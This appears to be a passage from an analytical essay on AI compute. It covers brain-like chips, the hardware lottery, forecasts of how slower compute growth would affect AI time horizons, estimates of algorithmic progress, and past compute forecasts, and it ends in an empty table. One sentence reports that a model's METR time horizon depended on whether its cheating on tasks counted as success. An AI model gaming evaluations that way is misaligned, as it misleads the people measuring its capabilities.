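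NorthPole is less suited to larger models. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model spread over 84 cards in six servers. Together, the servers drew 10 kilowatts and generated about 10,300 tokens per second, so each token took almost 1 joule. The H100 serving 64 users needed 0.091 joules per token for a model of the same size. Even if that figure is doubled to allow for the rest of the data centre, the H100 is still about five times as efficient. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the two tests used different models and software, and NorthPole generated tokens more than seven times as fast for each user.

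The likely reason is that most of the NorthPole cards were idle. A token has to pass through about 80 stages in order, and the model can't start a user's next token until it has finished the previous one. With 28 users, at most 28 stages can be busy at once. More users would keep more stages busy, but each needs memory for the conversation so far, and the cards had none left. Doubling the text per user from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 halved the number of users and the total output.

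All 28 users together had room for about 57,000 tokens, while ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes AI agents with inputs of 100,000 to 400,000 tokens. A 120-billion-parameter model needs 440 NorthPole cards. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would need about 3,700, although two Rubin chips have enough memory for its weights at 4 bits per weight. Keeping all the memory inside the processor saves energy but uses a huge amount of silicon. Ma and Patterson note that the companies Cerebras and Groq tried this approach and later had to add external memory as language models outgrew their chips.

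Software is another obstacle. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for individual neurons and find substitutes for functions that Loihi 2 can't calculate directly. Ma and Patterson report a similar problem with putting processors inside memory chips, where programmers have to cut a language model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to communicate. If the processor sits on a separate chip close to the memory, the pieces can be about a thousand times larger.

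### Borrowing from the brain

The case for brain-like chips assumes that conventional chips are nearing the limits of their energy efficiency, that brain-like chips can avoid those limits, and that energy matters enough to justify the change. The first assumption is doubtful for at least the next decade, even on a pessimistic estimate of the limits. The second is only partly true. Loihi 2 and NorthPole save energy on memory, but they still use digital transistors and wires, so their arithmetic has the same physical limits as an H100's. Analog or reversible circuits could do better in principle.

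Conventional chips can also adopt the useful parts of brain-like designs one at a time. Google's AI chips have a matrix unit with a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) explains that the grid reuses each number more than 100 times after fetching it and cuts the overhead energy per operation more than tenfold. Rubin uses 4-bit numbers and can skip two out of every four values when they are close to zero, a more rigid version of the way Loihi 2 skips silent neurons. ServeTheHome reports that operators can cool Rubin with water at 45 °C, often without a chiller.

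Memory is also moving closer to the arithmetic circuits. Ma and Patterson estimate that putting processing circuits in the bottom layer of a stack of high-bandwidth memory would cut power two- to threefold at the same bandwidth. Stacks are harder to cool, but text generation needs relatively little arithmetic, so the circuits could run slowly. Nvidia already sells racks of Groq chips, which keep much of their memory beside the arithmetic circuits, to work alongside its Rubin chips. Nvidia itself projects that the combination will deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its previous generation for trillion-parameter models.

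Energy is also a small part of the total cost. Ho and colleagues estimate that five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip itself, so a chip that needed no electricity would lower the combined cost by only 9%. Power infrastructure adds about 40% of the chip's price, and a chip that avoided both expenses would save about a third of the new total. Brain-like chips become much more attractive where extra power is unavailable, as in a satellite, a small robot or a data centre waiting years for a grid connection.

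If energy limits did favour brain-like chips, general learning methods would still be winning, because these chips run them too. Loihi 2 learned to balance a pole by reinforcement learning, and both it and NorthPole ran language models trained on text. NorthPole's 8-billion-parameter model also relied on GPUs. DeBole and colleagues trained it for up to two weeks on eight H100s to recover the accuracy it lost when its numbers were stored at lower precision.

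### The hardware lottery

The choice of chip could still affect which learning method wins. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, even when they are no better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were poor at multiplying large matrices. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics, were good at it. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

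This qualifies Sutton's account. Cheap computation helped general methods, but it helped neural networks much more once it came in a form they could use. Like Brooks, Hooker worries that today's specialised chips hold back other ideas. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's chips. Capsule networks may also have been a worse idea, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how a method would have done on different hardware.

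A stall in chip efficiency would weaken one cause of the hardware lottery, because unusual designs, including brain-like ones, would have longer to earn back their development cost. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. Suppose a startup designs a chip four times as efficient as today's best, and the efficiency of conventional chips doubles every 2.7 years. After three years of development, the startup's chip would be only about 1.9 times as efficient as the best conventional one. If conventional chips had stopped improving, it would still be four times as efficient.

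But the startup would still have to compete with decades of software written for GPUs, and a new learning method might save energy without a new chip. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that today's hardware may have held back methods such as text diffusion. A diffusion model drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several passes, so it does more arithmetic each time it reads its weights. Ma and Patterson point out that diffusion mainly requires more arithmetic, which is much easier to supply than faster memory. If the energy used by memory became the main limit, laboratories could switch to diffusion and keep their GPUs.

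## How much would AI progress slow if computation grew more slowly?

If chips stopped getting cheaper for the work they do, the world's computing capacity might grow by 20% a year instead of more than doubling. How much this would slow AI progress depends on where better algorithms come from. Algorithms would keep improving if researchers find better ones mainly by thinking, but their progress would slow along with computation if researchers need ever larger experiments.

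*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress depends on experiments, and predicts that if computation grows half as fast, AI will improve half as fast. Results from 2026 suggest that progress is less strictly tied to computation than this, but they don't show that it could continue at its present pace without more computation.

### Time horizons

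The model measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures measure how long the tasks would take a person, and the AI may work much faster. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

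### From computation to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues start with two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is the computation used for training. A is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. F is some function that turns this "effective compute" into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the computation available for experiments, and λ measures how much more progress extra experiments bring. β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If E keeps growing steadily, A settles into steady growth too, because the growth rate stays constant only when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. This gives

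growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where growth means the logarithmic rate.

Two observations complete the argument. Computation and time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. According to the model, this can happen only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always raises the horizon by the same percentage. F must then be a power law, with Y proportional to (AC)^γ. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total computation, then

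growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computation

The terms before "growth of computation" are constant, so halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the time horizon.

### A worked example

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If computation quadruples every year, algorithms improve 4^0.95 = 3.7-fold a year, and effective compute grows 4 × 3.7 = 15-fold. The time horizon then grows 15^0.454 = 3.4-fold a year, so it doubles every 6.8 months, close to the historical rate.

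The same calculation for slower growth gives the results below. One week means 40 working hours and one month means 167.

| Growth of computation per year | What could cause it | Horizon doubles every | Time from one-week to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × | The example above | 6.8 months | 1.2 years |
| 2.5 × | Recent growth of the leading AI supercomputers | 10 months | 1.8 years |
| 1.9 × | The same growth in spending, but no better chips | 15 months | 2.5 years |
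| 1.6 × | Spending up 20% a year, chips improving 35% a year | 20 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 × | Spending up 20% a year, no better chips | 4.3 years | 8.9 years |

If chips stopped improving, the effect would be much larger when spending is growing slowly. The time computation takes to double would lengthen by less than half if spending grew 1.9-fold a year, but it would become more than two and a half times as long if spending grew 20% a year.

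The model has no separate term for researchers. Whitfill and colleagues also considered a case where algorithmic progress depends on both staff and experiments, and staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. In that case, halving the growth of computation would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of computation should fall on a straight line when both horizon and computation are on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes, trained by nearly the same method. They had to infer the horizons of most of these models from other benchmarks.

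A single slope for both families explained most of the variation, with an R² of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained small and large Llamas on the same amount of text, which wastes some of the larger models' computation. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

This supports the power law over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training computation. But it tests only the link between training and horizons, not whether better algorithms need more experiments. Some flattening remained after the adjustment. When Whitfill and colleagues let the benefit of extra computation shrink as models grew, slower growth in computation delayed one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

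### Forecasts to 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, in which spending roughly follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In this forecast, AI first completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if computation had stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

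The delay is longer at 80% because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown begins. GPT-5's 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Closing that gap takes 17 months if horizons double every 6.8 months, but more than ten years if they double every 4.3 years.

The forecast assumes that only spending growth slows, while computation per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. If computation per dollar stopped improving too, the delay would be longer. For example, with spending growing 20% a year after the slowdown, the move from one-week to one-month tasks would then take almost nine years instead of just over three.

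### What METR measured in 2026

Progress in 2026 was much faster than the old trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, put the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. METR published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra had reached a time horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgment.

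Starting from GPT-5's horizon, one doubling every seven months would have reached only about ten hours by November 2026. At the new pace, AI would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown starts. The forecast's dates are therefore outdated, although a later slowdown could still delay longer tasks.

The measurements also cast doubt on the model. With the values in the worked example, computation would have to grow almost 14-fold a year to produce a doubling every 3.6 months, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

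Some of this gap could be measurement error, because METR's older test had few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady growth in the horizon may therefore hide changes in the pace of real improvement.

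But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used a different measure, an index combining many benchmarks, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, laboratories began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from which attempts succeed.

Shifting computation to reinforcement learning could speed up progress temporarily without more chips. If a laboratory raises reinforcement learning's share of its training computation from 1% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 50 times as much computation, but the laboratory can't repeat the increase. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027. As of November 2026, METR's figures did not show a slowdown.

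### Do better algorithms need more computation?

The largest uncertainty in the model is whether algorithmic progress depends on the amount of computation available for experiments. AI companies do use a lot of computation for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, and the other 90% went to experiments and other training. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

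This doesn't prove that the experiments were necessary. Over the same years, computation and staff grew quickly and algorithms improved quickly, so past data can't easily separate their effects. An attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

How much algorithmic progress depends on computation matters most if computation stops growing. If progress didn't depend on computation at all, algorithms could keep improving 3.7-fold a year on a fixed stock of chips, and time horizons would double about every 14 months, half as fast as in the worked example.

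If progress does depend on experiments, the growth rate on a fixed stock of computation would fall towards zero, as the proportional rule implies, but only gradually. Suppose β is 1, which means that a fixed amount of experimentation adds the same absolute amount to A every year. A would then be 7.6 times as high after five years and 14 times as high after ten. The time horizon would be 2.5 times as long after five years and 3.3 times as long after ten. Ten years on a fixed stock would therefore produce roughly as much progress as one year does when computation quadruples annually.

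### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training computation each year's new methods need for the same result. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and others, 2024) estimated a threefold gain a year for pretraining alone, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) compared models by overall capability and found a sixfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ho of tenfold for the whole training process.

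MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model's result falls 16- to 60-fold per year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result is mostly due to a few unusually wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Matching a wasteful model with less computation requires much less progress than improving on an efficient one.

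| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anson Ho and others, 2024 | 3 × | Pretraining |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 × (95% interval 1.9 to 37) | All training, inferred from time horizons |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 × | Frontier models |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 × | The whole training process |
| MIRI | 16–60 × | Catching up with earlier models |

All of these estimates come from years when training runs were getting larger, so they may be too high for a period when runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Hans Gundlach and others that pretraining algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, compared with 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. One reason is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that the transformer's advantage over the older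 LSTM design grows as training runs get larger. If runs stopped growing, laboratories would keep the gains they already have but miss the extra gains that come with larger runs.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found something similar by training small models with the methods and text collections of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 1.9 a year. Patel and Han think that work on models mainly made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. Laboratories would have less use for that work if growth in computation stalled. Better data would still help even if chips didn't improve, although there is a limit to how much people can gain by filtering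 the same internet text again.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction for scale is small, because companies probably compare each model with one from only a few months earlier. In his invented example, a company triples its training computation in a year. It measures a gain of about 3.3-fold at the new scale, but would have measured 2.5-fold at the old one. Compounded over five years, however, 3.3-fold a year comes to about 390-fold and 2.5-fold a year to about 100-fold.

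### Kaplan's statement

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest recent evidence that progress doesn't require ever larger training runs. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, adds that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP for training, and many used far less. Some of these were the most capable models available. Kaplan thought a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

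A training run of 10²⁶ operations is modest by current standards. The 200,000 chips in xAI's Colossus could complete one in about two weeks if each ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed. A freeze in the world's computing capacity would therefore leave plenty for runs of this size.

Kaplan's data also show how much models can improve after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well before reinforcement learning, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to 149.

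This is good evidence that the size of the training run is a poor measure of progress, but much weaker evidence that progress could continue without growth in total computation. Kaplan called computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Anthropic found its better algorithms by running many more experiments, its results would fit the model of Whitfill and colleagues quite well. Checking this would require knowing how quickly Anthropic's computation for experiments grew, which Kaplan's statement about training runs doesn't establish.

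### Progress at a constant price

A model can also score higher on a test by using more computation to answer each question. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of recent progress came from this. They collected the prices of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025, then compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose at a constant price.

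On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores at a constant price rose only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and on a set of competition mathematics problems. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more with programming and mathematics, since it can improve a model without making each answer more expensive. The programming result is less certain because it is based on only 19 models.

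Progress at a constant price would be somewhat slower if chips stopped getting cheaper, because the same money bought more computation each year during the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. The price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. When they tried to remove the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the fall was about threefold a year. So if chips had stopped getting cheaper but algorithms had improved at the same rate, a task that cost $9 in one year would have cost about $3 the next and $1 the year after.

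Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. A stall would therefore probably affect the best available performance more than the cost of what AI can already do.

### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

The main argument against a severe slowdown is that AI systems could do more of the research themselves. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. If each round made the next one sufficiently easier, progress could accelerate without any new chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen, and they say that their model stops applying if it does.

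In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, this feedback makes AI progress accelerate on its own if one extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, they estimated that each point had added about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is too little for progress to accelerate with a fixed stock of computation, although the figure seems to be rising.

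Feedback below the threshold would still help a great deal. The table extends the earlier example of a fixed stock, in which β is 1 and algorithms initially improve 3.7-fold a year. In the table, a 9% gain per point counts as 9/15, or 60%, of the feedback needed.

| Help from AI researchers | Algorithmic efficiency after 5 years | Time horizon after 5 years | Time horizon after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
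| None | 7.6 × | 2.5 × | 3.3 × |
| 9% per point | 25 × | 4.3 × | 8 × |
| 15% per point | 720 × | 20 × | 400 × |

At 15%, help from AI exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so algorithms keep improving at the original rate. Above 15%, they improve faster and faster until something else limits them.

Experiments are the most likely obstacle. Suppose designing an experiment takes a week and running it on the available chips takes another. An AI that designs experiments instantly would only double the number a team can run. To go faster, it would have to choose better experiments or learn as much from smaller ones. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, even a perfect AI engineer can at most double its speed.

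Recent evidence from Anthropic is hard to interpret. In November, AP (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible explanations.

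Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whose progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an unusually large increase in training computation could also have contributed. Neither change would sustain growth on a fixed stock of chips.

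Computation affects the pace of progress even in a forecast where AI takes over research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15% of companies' computation from January 2027, down from 64% in their example, would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway improvement, by a year. If they are right, having much less computation for research would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

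### More time for hand-built systems

Slower progress would give hand-built systems more time to be useful without making them better. Suppose a company needs three years to build a rule-based system for a task that AI can't yet do. If computation quadruples every year, the AI time horizon grows almost 40-fold in that time, and a general model may well do the task before the rules are finished. If computation grows only 20% a year, the horizon grows about 1.6-fold, and the rules might stay ahead for years.

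Where learned models are already better, the company would gain nothing from the delay.

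## Have earlier forecasts of a compute slowdown come true?

Growth in training compute has already slowed once, though not because chips stopped improving. In the 2010s, the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than elevenfold a year. Since 2020, it has grown about fivefold a year for leading language models, according to Epoch AI. Some researchers predicted this slowdown, but they expected it to affect AI progress more than it did.

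### The price of fewer errors

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to estimate how much computation further progress would require. They collected 1,058 papers on five tasks, such as translation and image classification, and compared the systems' error rates with the computation they needed.

Their best data came from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to test whether a program can name the main object in each. They plotted error against computation on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.11. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(1/0.11), or about 500 times as much computation. Computation here means the number of operations in one pass through the network. When they used the total computing capacity of the training hardware instead, halving the error took about 16,000 times as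 much.

In theory, halving the error could take as little as 16 times as much computation. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. If the network has to grow in proportion to its data, it also needs four times as many parameters. Computation grows with the product of the two, which gives 4 × 4 = 16. Halving the error has taken more than that in practice, and Thompson and colleagues took the gap as a sign that better methods were possible.

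They also used a simulation to show why flexible methods need so much data and computation. Only 10 of 1,000 possible inputs affected the answer. A model restricted to the right 10 needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while one that considered all 1,000 needed 1,500. A penalty for using too many inputs reduced this to 175. But if an expert chose the 10 inputs and got one wrong, the restricted model eventually stopped improving and the flexible one overtook it. This is the pattern Sutton describes, although the flexible model still needed a lot of computation.

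In 2020 the best ImageNet systems had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. Thompson and colleagues projected that cutting the error rate to 5% would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost $100 billion, and that cutting it to 1% would cost $10²⁰, roughly a million times the world's yearly output. They didn't expect anyone to pay these amounts, and concluded that researchers would soon have to make deep learning much more efficient or switch to other kinds of machine learning.

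Errors fell with less additional computation than the line implied. By June 2022 Google's CoCa had reached an error rate of 9.0%. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 7.3 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 2.6 × 10²² for Noisy Student, which Thompson and colleagues had named as the leading system. Their two measures implied a 9- to 31-fold increase in computation, but the actual increase was less than threefold. This compares only two models, but it points to a weakness in the method. Computation and algorithms had improved together in the older data, so a line fitted to computation alone will be too pessimistic if algorithms keep improving while computation grows more slowly.

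A commenter on the Alignment Forum complained that the 2020 version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* ignored earlier research on scaling. Such research often trains one kind of model at several sizes, and some of it found much faster gains. In a 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues replied that fast gains may only show that the small versions are bad. NASNet, a family of image classifiers, seemed to need only about 40 times as much computation to halve its error. If that trend had continued, a NASNet trained with as much computation as one of the largest vision models would have had an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than that of any real system. No such NASNet appeared, which supports their reply, though perhaps nobody tried to build one.

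The revision also cut the projected cost of reaching 5% from $100 billion to $1 billion, for about 10²⁶ FLOP. At March 2026 rental prices for H100s, with the chips running at 40% of their peak speed, that computation would cost about $160 million.

### Georgetown's forecast

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made a more specific prediction. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the computation behind the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser priced the continuation of this trend at what Google charged to rent its chips:

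| Cost of the largest training run | Comparable to | Date on the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | October 2022 |
| $13.25 billion | Finding the Higgs boson | May 2023 |
| $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of GDP | October 2024 |
| More than $20 trillion | American GDP | June 2026 |

Even if computation per dollar had doubled every two years, the cost would have passed American GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later than without that improvement. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break "well before 2026" and might already have broken.

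They were right about this. On the old trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would have used almost 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The largest run publicly known by July 2026, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, some 35,000 times less. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. No single run is known to have cost as much as finding the Higgs boson.

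But total spending on AI did reach the scale of Apollo. Hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 is $777 billion, well above the $450 billion in the table. Much of this money paid for chips to run experiments and serve customers, and a forecast about single training runs could not include that spending.

Lohn and Musser also expected a shortage of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, and calculated that if the old trend continued, training a single model by the end of 2025 would require every AI chip in data centres for three years. Chips did become scarce, but supply kept growing quickly.

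The forecasters were too pessimistic about chip prices. Nvidia's A100 offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than the V100, and they thought the gains from using fewer bits per number were nearly exhausted. Nvidia then moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and performance per dollar kept rising.

Lohn and Musser's weakest argument was about parallelisation, or dividing one training run among many chips. The largest language model of 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 4,480 GPUs. Each copy of the model was split among 280 of them, which had to keep exchanging results. Lohn and Musser called this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts doubted that developers could divide the work much further. Less than three years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 16,000 GPUs.

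### Whether algorithms made up the difference

Lohn and Musser thought better algorithms could not fully replace the lost growth in computation. By 2018, matching the image classifier AlexNet took a twenty-fifth of the computation it had taken in 2012, so algorithms became 1.7 times as efficient each year. If computation also grew 11.5-fold a year, effective compute grew about 20-fold a year.

Computation has grown fivefold a year and algorithmic gains in language models have added a factor of three to six a year, so effective compute has grown 15- to 30-fold a year since 2020. The comparison is rough because the older figure is for images and the newer ones are for language, but algorithms seem to have made up most or all of the difference. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress.

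Anthropic's figures fit this too. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which the old trend would have reached around the start of 2022. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Nesov replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, having used more.

### AlphaFold

Lohn and Musser expected researchers to rely less on brute force and concentrate more on particular applications. They suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, might be an early sign of this. Training it took a few weeks on 16 of Google's TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 needed.

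The first AlphaFold, from 2018, used a convolutional network much like those for images to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids. A separate procedure then folded the chain to fit those distances. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, learned the whole task from sequence to shape, but DeepMind built much more geometry into the network. For example, if amino acids A and B are close together and so are B and C, then A and C can't be far apart. DeepMind added layers that update the network's information about each pair using the pair's relationships to each of the remaining amino acids. It also designed the part that builds the final shape so that rotating the protein wouldn't affect the result. AlphaFold 2 took about 30 times as much training computation as its predecessor, so built-in structure and computation both increased.

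DeepMind removed some of that structure in AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. The model starts with atoms in random positions and gradually moves them into place. Its design doesn't guarantee that it will treat a rotated protein the same way, so DeepMind trained it on randomly rotated examples. It also does less processing of related proteins from other species. These changes made it easier to handle DNA, RNA and drug molecules, for which rules about amino acids are little use. AlphaFold 3 kept the layers that compare three positions at a time, so it is still much more specialised than a language model.

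The move to AlphaFold 3 fits Sutton's lesson better than it fits Lohn and Musser's prediction. General models have also spread into biology, AlphaFold's field. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, almost as many as acknowledge using specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Specialised systems are still useful, but the leading AI companies did not turn to them when growth in computation slowed.

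### Epoch's forecast for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
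| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The last constraint exists because some steps of training have to happen one after another, however many chips a company owns.

Epoch expected power to run short first. Training Llama 3.1 took 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected the power needed to rise only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 gigawatts, because chips would become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers would double that efficiency, and runs would last three times as long. If chips stopped becoming more efficient, the same run would need over 20 gigawatts.

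Training runs grew as expected until mid-2025. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, which matches fourfold growth a year. On that trend, the record would be about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, seven times Grok 4's total. No run of that size is publicly known, although companies now disclose so little that one may exist. If the largest run in December 2026 were still the size of Grok 4's, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 4.5-fold a year.

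Chip production still looks sufficient. Epoch's central estimate was 100 million H100-equivalents available for training in 2030. Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. If its shipments grew 2.5-fold a year from then on, it would ship another 100 million H100-equivalents in under three years. Power may still become the tightest limit, but chips were scarcer in 2026.

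Epoch forecast what would be possible if companies were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. If companies can keep building leading models with 10²⁶ FLOP, they may prefer to spend the money on experiments.

### Are the returns fading?

More recently, sceptics have asked whether more computation is worth buying, even for companies that can afford it. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker questioned whether bigger is always better. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly.

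Her main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), an investor's commentary on the essay, she found this trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. For example, Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

But a small model can still need a lot of computation if it trains on more text. At roughly six operations per parameter for each token, the figures are:

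| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
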